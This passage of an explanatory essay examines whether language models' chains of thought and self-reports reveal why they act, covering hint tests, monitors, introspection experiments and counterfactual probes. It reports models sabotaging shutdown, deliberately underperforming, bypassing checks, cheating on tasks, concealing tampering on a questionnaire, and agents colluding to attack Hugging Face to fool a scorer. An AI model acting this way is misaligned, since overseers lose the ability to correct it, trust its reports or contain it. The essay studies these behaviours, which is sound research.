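A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next word is given the text so far, picks one, and adds it. If a model multiplying 24 by 36 writes that 24 times 30 is 720 and 24 times 6 is 144, those figures become part of the text it uses to calculate the total. The working a model writes before an answer or an action is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) describes how users originally obtained one by telling the model to reason step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write one without being told.

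The model may use the 720 to reach its total, in which case changing it to 730 would probably change the total. A sentence such as "I split 36 into 30 and 6" describes the calculation, and may be true or false. The steps could also neither affect the answer nor describe how the model reached it. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning steps by removing them. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues argued that if the model gives the same answer without the steps, it has only justified an answer it would have given anyway. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a preprint, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, by removing one sentence at a time. In general-purpose models this changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Models trained to reason with reinforcement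 learning depended more on their steps.

But a model may have used a sentence it didn't need. If someone deletes the line about 24 times 6, the model can work out the product again. Similarly, the woman who vacuums at seven may be acting out of spite even if she would have vacuumed then anyway.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on people, because the researcher controls what influences the answer:

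1. She asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer, say A.
2. She asks again, but adds a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the model doesn't switch to C, she sets the case aside. If it does, the hint probably made the difference.
4. She checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion as an influence.

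Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, they gave the model worked examples in which the correct option was always the same letter. Features like this changed models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use such results, says Turpin and colleagues refuted the simple view that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

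In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a hint test on two reasoning models. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

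Percentages like these depend heavily on the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated it with DeepSeek R1 and got 74.8% instead of 39%. Its hints were more explicit, and it accepted a wider range of remarks as a mention. The company running the model may also have updated it. Reasoning models do seem to mention hints more often than other models, as Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*

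The difference between the two figures affects how much a reader can infer when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the hint decided the answer, and that models never mention hints they didn't use. If a model mentions 25% of the hints it uses, the omission lowers that probability only to 43%, compared with about 20% if the model mentions 74.8% of them.

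A model's denial that something influenced its answer isn't conclusive either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models used a hint in a question to answer it but wrote that they had seen no hints. The bystanders in Latané and Darley's experiments likewise denied that other people's presence had affected them.

### Can a hint shape the reasoning without appearing in it?

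Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments for C, and it writes down a good one and answers C because of it. The test would count this chain of thought as unfaithful because it leaves out the opinion, although the model did rely on the argument.

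To see whether hints do work through the written steps, they recombined questions and chains of thought. They took steps that a model had written after seeing the hint, but that did not mention it, and attached them to the original question without the hint. They then measured

P(C with the new steps) − P(C with the original steps)

where the question is the same both times and contains no hint. If the probability of C rises from 10% to 40%, for example, the new steps carry 30 percentage points of the hint's influence without naming it. Zaman and Srivastava measured the hint's direct effect in the opposite way, by adding the hint to the question and keeping the original steps.

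When the hint was the professor's opinion, the new steps raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models tested, on every set of questions. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect. When the hint was a label in the question's metadata that gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger. Results were more mixed in larger models. In the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the steps written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

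Zaman and Srivastava also let models try the same question repeatedly. With 16 attempts, one small model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model had left the hint out to save space. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of attempts would also reach about 89% after 16 attempts, and a reader normally sees only one attempt. Extra attempts hardly helped the small models mention the less obvious hints.

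The experiment with recombined steps is more convincing. The hint may have led the model to write an argument for C, and that argument may then have led it to answer C, much as the position of a pair of stockings may have made them feel smoother to a shopper. A reader can learn from such a text what the model relied on, but not whether it was only agreeing with a professor.

### When a model needs the written steps

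A model can use a hint that states the answer without writing anything down. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the chain of thought should be more revealing when the model can't do the task without it. METR gave three models maths questions that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to understand, such as an email exchange containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and a remark that adding 4 to the riddle's solution would give the answer to the maths question.

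METR collected 21,272 attempts in which the model needed written steps to use the clue. It found only three in which the model might have left out both its main steps and any mention of the clue.

This is a lenient standard. METR illustrates it with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7, and answers 23. METR counts this reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense because it includes the calculation, even though the model gives a false account of where the calculation came from. Under a stricter standard that required models to admit using the clue, they were unreliable even with difficult clues.

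METR replies that a chain of thought can be informative without being completely honest. It had another AI model judge whether each chain of thought came from a model using a clue or solving the problem itself. The judge caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 26. But METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and it accepts that this may have made them mention the clues more often. Using a clue may also be easier to tell apart from solving a hard problem than a bad motive is from a good one.

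Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records of a simulation in which another, GPT-6 Astra, had broken rules. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not say how many records this involved or why the monitor did worse. The reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable. In other tests that Exame mentions, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

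### How Claude added 36 and 59

A model can add two small numbers without writing any steps, so researchers have to look inside it to see how it gets the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers traced two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92, and the other determined the last digit, 5. Together they produced the model's answer, 95.

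When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people explain their own behaviour using shared theories.

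This shows that a model's account of its method can be wrong, but the account was of how the model added, not why. A person who knows why she is adding two numbers may not know how her brain does it. The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation was closer to a recollection than to a chain of thought.

Anthropic's researchers also asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, and suggested an answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion and invented intermediate steps that led to it. When they asked for the square root of 0.64, an easier problem, they found that the model's internal computation included the steps it wrote down.

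These tracings are useful for checking what the model writes because they are a different kind of evidence. But Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model.

### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models are harder to mislead. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose testing whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases, which it should if it gives the model's real criteria. This test doesn't depend on catching the model in an error.

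For example, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether he has heart disease, and explains why. An observer, which is another AI model, then has to predict what the first model will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers measure

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

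If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped observers predict the behaviour of every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. The researchers also ran a version of the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had demanded, asking other models that had given the same answer to explain it. Observers predicted better from a model's own explanation than from an outside model's, even when the outside model was more capable. This suggests a model's explanations draw on something about itself that an outsider can't work out.

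An explanation can help an observer predict a model's behaviour even if it gives the wrong reason for that behaviour. Suppose a model's judgments about patients depend on their age, but its explanation mentions their cholesterol. The explanation could still help an observer predict those judgments, because older patients tend to have higher cholesterol.

In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The stated principle fits only the first choice, while a preference for saving the women fits both.

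Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this as a general problem for tests of models' explanations. The same model can give different answers and explanations to an identical question, and asking for an explanation may itself change the answer.

Developers have not settled on a standard test of whether a model's written reasoning reflects why it acted. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), none of the leading companies reports a comprehensive set of these faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind has covered the subject mainly in separate research.

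### Models that report what they care about

Adam Morris, who led the study of how people choose homes, later helped run a version with language models, reported in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). Unlike in the human study, the researchers could decide in advance what would influence the models' choices.

Researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. They gave each feature a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 of each character's choices, but not the weights.

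The researchers then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. They asked the models to report the weights in separate sessions, so that the models couldn't work them out by looking back at their choices. For comparison, they asked the original models, which hadn't had this training and could only guess what the characters wanted. Finally, they trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

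| Who reported the weights | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Practice also helped with characters whose preferences the researchers had not chosen. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues consider models that have had this practice about as accurate as people.

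Because the weights were random, common sense can't explain the models' accurate reports. That explanation is hard to rule out with people. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models looked inward. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also have trained it to say that it likes low ceilings, without what it says depending on how it chooses. Its report would then be accurate, but later training could make it inaccurate by changing the choices and not the report.

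This practice rewarded the models for matching weights that the researchers already knew. By Goodhart's law, training that rewards reasoning text for how it looks makes the text weaker evidence of what produced the answer.

### Can a model notice a planted thought?

A more direct test of introspection is to insert a concept into a model and ask whether the model detects it. A concept corresponds roughly to a pattern of numerical activity inside a language model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added such patterns to Claude models while they were running. He told the models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. In one trial, he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified it.

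Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and almost never reported an injection when there was none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). A positive report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial is only weak evidence against one, because the models missed about four out of five. Even a correct report can contain invented details. Claude also described the capital letters as "overly intense", which Lindsey thinks may be an embellishment encouraged by the question's wording.

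Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) examined both the answers that openly available models wrote and the probabilities they gave to possible answers. The probabilities shifted when the researchers injected a concept, even though the models usually denied noticing anything. In another study, a model given a little extra training detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms.

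Critics suspect that the models detect only that something is unusual. In one experiment, models that could detect injections couldn't reliably distinguish them from matching changes to their input text. Detecting anomalies would still be useful, but it wouldn't give a model access to its ordinary reasons, which aren't anomalies.

Noticing a concept is also different from knowing how it affected an answer. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment remembered the word pairs but didn't realise that these had influenced their answers.

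## Can experiments show why an AI model did something?

Researchers can come close to rerunning a language model's decision. They can give it the same instructions and documents hundreds of times, and it will remember nothing of the earlier attempts. They can then run a counterfactual test, which means changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Nobody can run such a test on Truman, because it would mean returning him to Potsdam, taking the Soviet Union out of the war, and seeing whether he still let the air force bomb Hiroshima.

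*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The researchers asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program that picks random numbers from 2 to 11, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the number labelled "max" was not the highest possible result. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, which shows that the original names had misled it.

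The names influenced Gemma's answer as position influenced the shoppers' choice of stockings. They were a cause of the answer, but nothing suggests that Gemma treated them as a reason for it. Motives are harder to test, because a researcher must guess which considerations might have mattered, then find a way to remove one without disturbing the others.

### Reading the reasoning, then testing it

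In *Model Incrimination* (2026), Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigate models that have done something worrying, to find out whether they acted with bad intent or were merely confused. Their method has two steps:

1. Read the model's chains of thought and list the explanations they suggest.
2. Change the prompt or the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour if one explanation is right but not if another is.

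This method can work even if the model's reasoning text misstates why it acted, because the text is used only to suggest hypotheses. But the researchers have no known answers about a model's motives to check their conclusions against, so they rely on agreement between independent experiments.

The same four researchers describe several cases in an online write-up. In one, DeepSeek R1 took an easy maths test and found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy had swapped hard questions for easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 was then asked on a form whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it often answered no.

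Singh, Kroiz and colleagues noticed that R1 kept writing in its reasoning that it was the same model as the note's author and should act consistently with it. They changed the author to a whistleblowing employee and left the weapons in the story. R1's false answers fell from 46.9% of runs to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by half at most. This suggests that opposition to weapons, the seemingly obvious motive, was not R1's only one, because changing the author should otherwise have made little difference.

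The reason for the tampering mattered too. When the earlier copy had changed the questions for fun, R1 concealed it in only one run out of 86. So R1 seems to have needed both a cause it approved of and an earlier copy that shared its view. As a further check, the researchers made R1 rewrite any sentence in its reasoning that mentioned who had written the note, and its false answers fell to 33%.

It is less clear that R1 concealed the tampering to be consistent. The earlier copy's note ended with the hope that its reader would understand, and R1 concealed the tampering much less often without that line. It may have been responding to that appeal as much as to a shared identity.

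Evidence from inside the model would depend less on what the model writes, but it has not yet helped much with this kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but almost never described one as causing the other.

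### The funding email

The most detailed case in the write-up concerns Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its task was to improve an email asking investors to fund a company based in Myanmar. It found a legal review in the company's files showing that the largest client was a government agency using the product to track ethnic minorities, including the Rohingya. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email.

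In its reasoning, Kimi wrote about human rights, the law, and investors who would be risking money without knowing the facts. It also often mentioned that the work was automated and that people rarely checked the logs, which might have made it feel responsible for speaking up. The researchers tested each of these possible motives by editing the files and instructions.

| Change to the situation | Runs in which Kimi disclosed the surveillance or raised concerns |
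|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| No mention of an automated workflow | 51% |
| Legal review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| Legal review says the work is lawful | 56% |
| Several factors removed together | About 3% |
| Surveillance replaced with mundane content | 0% |

The last row is a control, which shows that Kimi does not add warnings to every funding email. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a position paper, recommends harmless controls like this one. It also recommends that researchers write down two to five rival explanations before they conclude that a model has bad intentions.

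The other rows suggest that Kimi had several reasons and that the ethical one mattered most. But they explain the rate of disclosure better than they explain any single disclosure. If removing the ethical content never causes a warning that Kimi would otherwise have left out, then 30 of every 65 warnings depended on that content. Nobody can tell which 30, just as nobody could tell which shoppers would have picked the right-hand stockings anyway. Ethics may also have played a part in the other 35, since Kimi may have had other reasons that would have been enough without it.

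### The reason Kimi cited most

The researchers also had Kimi write a note for auditors explaining each change to the email. In the runs where it disclosed the surveillance, it cited protecting investors in 100% of notes, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet ethics, the least cited of the three, had the largest effect. Removing the ethical content lowered the disclosure rate by 30 percentage points, compared with 11 for removing the risk to investors and nine for removing doubts about legality.

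Singh and colleagues suggest that Kimi's notes overstate reasons that sound like obligations. An employee writing for an auditor might do the same. A reason that appears in every note also can't help anyone predict when Kimi will disclose.

When the researchers made Kimi rank its motives instead, it most often put human rights first, with the law second and investors fourth. This agrees better with the experiments. But Kimi also most often put human rights first when the researchers showed it complete runs as if another agent had produced them. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the ranking is no evidence of special self-knowledge, because Kimi gave the same answer when it was acting as an observer.

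The difference between 30 points and 11 may partly reflect how thorough each edit was. To remove the ethical content, the researchers made the client track vehicles instead of people, which probably also made the company look less risky to investors and less likely to be breaking the law. To remove the risk to investors, they rewrote the legal review's section on that risk to say there was none, which Kimi could doubt. It would take several differently worded edits of each kind to be confident about which effect is larger.

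Whether Kimi disclosed the surveillance also depended heavily on who would receive the email. It did so in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 65% for investors and 56% for a possible buyer. The rate was only 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. The researchers conclude that Kimi mainly warned people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information, rather than simply objecting to surveillance wherever it could.

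This fits most of the figures, but someone who cared only about human rights might produce some of them too. She might tell the board because it could drop the client, and say nothing to landlords, who couldn't. She might hesitate to send a confidential legal review to a newspaper. The low rate for the regulator is harder to explain this way, since a regulator has the power to act. The researchers asked Kimi directly after 70 of its disclosures to investors, and all 70 times it chose protecting the recipient over holding the company to account. But answers that uniform may show only which option sounded better.

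### Factors that hide one another

Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden seemed to make almost no difference. Kimi's disclosure rate fell from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. With several other factors already removed, the rate fell from 18% to 13%. But the legal review also mentioned that the company's investor materials described the client only vaguely. When the researchers deleted that sentence as well, moving the company to Sweden cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

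Kimi could apparently object either to misleading investors or to doing such work in Myanmar, but when it already had the first objection, the second added little. A researcher who changed one factor at a time would therefore have concluded that the country was irrelevant. The same difficulty arises with the woman who vacuums at seven.

Testing combinations solves this in principle, but the number of combinations doubles with each new factor. Ten factors that can each be present or absent give 1,024 versions of the situation, and running each one 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs. This is more practical for a short email task than for an agent that works for hours.

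The effects can also be hard to explain. In a variant of the story, the client used surveillance to move people out of the way of new infrastructure. A general assurance that this was legal cut disclosure from 62% to 33%, while an assurance citing particular laws cut it only to 46%. The researchers don't know why the general assurance reduced disclosure more.

### Did Kimi K2 Thinking know the user would object?

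A related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to add an automatic check to a software project and save the result. The check looks for places where the code uses the wrong kind of data. The project already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the model from saving its work. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors.

The model's reasoning included remarks that fixing everything would be a lot of work. If it was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had instead misunderstood the task as leaving the errors alone, it should sometimes say so when asked about the same situation as an outsider, but it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model does tend to choose options that take less effort.

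The researchers separately tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut. Someone who knows he has done wrong may try to hide it, so they let the model choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would find it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut.

This is some evidence that the model didn't think it was defying the user, but Kroiz and colleagues are right not to rely on it. The model may have suspected a test, or failed to see which review would expose what it had done. Like many people, it may also have been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it.

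More runs would not remove these doubts. Suppose the researchers think there is a 50% chance that the model knew and, if it did, a 50% chance that the test would reveal it. If the test doesn't work on this model, it will miss the knowledge every time, so repeating it can't lower the probability that the model knew below about 33%. The researchers would need a different test, preferably one that has already caught a model known to be hiding something.

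### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, which looks like self-preservation. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged it even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

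*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by a Google DeepMind team that included Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reinterpreted the result. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was trying to finish the problems, which it took to be its main task. In some of its reasoning, it considered whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, all stopped resisting when the team told them that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems.

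One reader objected that a model could still see the advantage of staying on but give more weight to a clear order. This is a good objection to the experiment with clearer instructions. But the team also ran a version in which the models had to shut down only after finishing the problems, and they complied every time. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have had the same motive to resist in this version, while one that wanted to finish its task would have had none. This result is therefore stronger evidence against a survival drive than the first experiment, though it doesn't rule out a weak one that instructions can override.

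The reader also argued that the distinction matters less than it seems, because a model with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off before finishing it. The team replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model resists shutdown only to finish what a user asked for, the user can add an instruction that shutdown comes first. Staying on is then a means to finishing the task, a nested reason like the one in the steel tariff example, and the reader and the team disagree about how dangerous that reason is.

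Palisade's original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer wording reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but did not always end it. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Their behaviour depended on how clear the shutdown instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Like Google DeepMind, the paper still describes the models as resisting in order to complete the task.

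### When an edit misses its target

Singh and colleagues found a similar confusion when DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test. A document said that any model scoring above 50% would be trained to lose its abilities instead of being deployed. R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs. This looked like self-protection, but its reasoning suggested that it often thought the user wanted a low score.

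The researchers first added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure R1's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning took the new sentence into account but gave the document more weight. Without seeing that reasoning, the researchers might have concluded that confusion explained less than half of the behaviour. More thorough edits reduced R1's rate to 4.2%, and similar edits reduced o3's from 31.6% to zero.

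Singh and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding explains nearly all of the behaviour. That is probably right, but their edits could have weakened the threat. One edit moved the warning into a list of changes to the document and marked it as removed. They meant this to show that the consequences still applied but the user hadn't intended R1 to see them. If R1 instead thought the threat was out of date, it would have stopped underperforming even if it had been doing so to protect itself.

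An edit can also introduce a new motive. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using unreliable hints, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by opening the file that contained the answer. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell to 56.5%. But Kimi also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which gave it another reason to look for the file. The fall therefore probably understates how much presenting the task as a serious assessment had encouraged cheating.

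Karvonen and colleagues try to screen out such cases when they test explanations at scale. They discard edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts with trivial rewording, such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna. They treat only an edit's measured effect as fact, and assume that many explanations based on those effects are partly wrong.

### Do models misbehave strategically?

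A model's behaviour in a single case may reflect an odd situation more than the model itself. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore varied 12 factors across 11 situations and 23 models in *Propensity Inference* (2026), collecting 628,653 samples. In each situation, the model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model.

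They called six of the factors strategic, because each should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included whether the model had a goal that conflicted with people's, whether anyone threatened to replace it, whether people would review its actions, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to consult people or avoid misaligned behaviour.

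The researchers then estimated how much each factor multiplied the odds of misbehaviour, where

odds = P(misbehaves) / P(does not)

Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. Strategic and non-strategic factors had about equal explanatory power. The strategic share was between 30% and 70% for most models and did not clearly rise or fall with model capability.

The "about half" figure depends on which factors the researchers chose, so the individual results are more informative. Giving a model a goal, or a conflict with people's goals, had the expected effect in 92% of the cases where it had a large effect. But whether misbehaving would succeed made little difference. An agent that misbehaves to bring about an outcome should do so less when it is less likely to succeed, just as Bob would have less reason to burn his garage if he wouldn't get the insurance money.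 This result is evidence against calculated misbehaviour, but it is weak because the situations conveyed the chance of success more subtly than the conflict.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, says the findings support the view that earlier examples of misbehaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious, saying that it provides no direct evidence on whether models are misaligned or scheming. One result shows why this caution is justified. Conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models when a user asked them to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. They often failed to send it, but many asked the user for clarification first, which is a sensible response to a conflict.

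The method also assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors. Kimi's funding email shows how this can fail. Moving the company to Sweden divided the odds of disclosure by about 1.3 in the original situation but by more than six once the other objections were gone, so an average would misstate the effect in both situations.

Another difficulty is that models rarely misbehaved in the first versions of these situations, so the researchers had to adjust the situations until the models did. Suppose a researcher keeps rewriting a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Almost any change might have had that effect, because she had selected a version in which the rate of misbehaviour happened to be high. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments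 on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, but they still designed the situations to produce misbehaviour.

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. In fewer than 10% of runs in the funding-email experiments, Kimi wrote that it might be in a test. It behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others, and the researchers excluded them from their analysis, but they could not exclude runs in which it suspected a test without writing so. In the AISI study, the Claude 4.5 models raised the possibility much more often, and they were more likely to do so when their goals conflicted with people's. The conflict may therefore have changed their behaviour partly because they suspected it wasn't real.

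## Can the motive behind a real AI incident be recovered from its logs?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went outside their task by joining an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

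Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), answers seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the attack. OpenAI had asked the researchers to add the last question.

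They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its full chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. By tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

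Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove it got in. In an estimated 30–40% of the programs, the flaw did not make this possible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they had read a paper about the test and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They hoped to find records on Hugging Face showing how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

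As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The agents' false belief about the scoring could still have motivated them, as Othello's false belief about Desdemona motivated him.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The order of events supports this. The agents could produce the flags by 9 July, two days before the main attack, so they had no need to steal them. Many were also already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solutions to steal. In the day or so before the attack, most activity on the board was about ways to fool the scorer.

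The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and list every motive each one expressed.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
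| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have expressed both of the most common motives. The AI readers judged that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records. But an agent could want records of other runs to learn about the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Both were also ways to get a passing score, so they are nested reasons like those behind the steel tariff.

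The 100 agents' accounts are also not independent, because all the agents had read the same board, where others explained what the attack was for. An agent that joined because everyone else was joining could have taken its explanation from the board. One agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the board. More than 90% of them joined the attack, which leaves few others to compare them with. If nearly every agent was interested in the scorer, that interest can't explain why a few stayed out. One agent that stayed out had called the attack malicious in its reasoning.

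Some agents' later behaviour is more informative. The agent that assigned much of the work on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. It had other agents look for a connection and seemed to lose interest when they found none. Overall activity also fell on 12 July, but this is weaker evidence because many runs had ended at the same moment, probably when something external shut them down.

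### Were they helping one another?

Only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping others, but some later acted in ways that look altruistic. They ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, to give the other agents information about the scorer.

A sacrifice is good evidence of concern for others only if the agent has something to lose. Many of these volunteers expected to fail anyway, because a flag from the wrong source already appeared in their transcripts. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only slightly about the others might have done the same. Another agent, which did have something to lose, had proposed a way to send the board information about the scorer after its own run ended. Minutes before submitting its work, it put its own score first and cancelled its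 attempt to send the information, because the attempt might have made it fail.

The agents may also have thought they were following instructions. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as orders. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded studying how the behaviour arose in training.

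Simple misunderstanding is less likely. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts for this and found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended. They found no agent that thought the attack was part of the task.

### The altered transcripts

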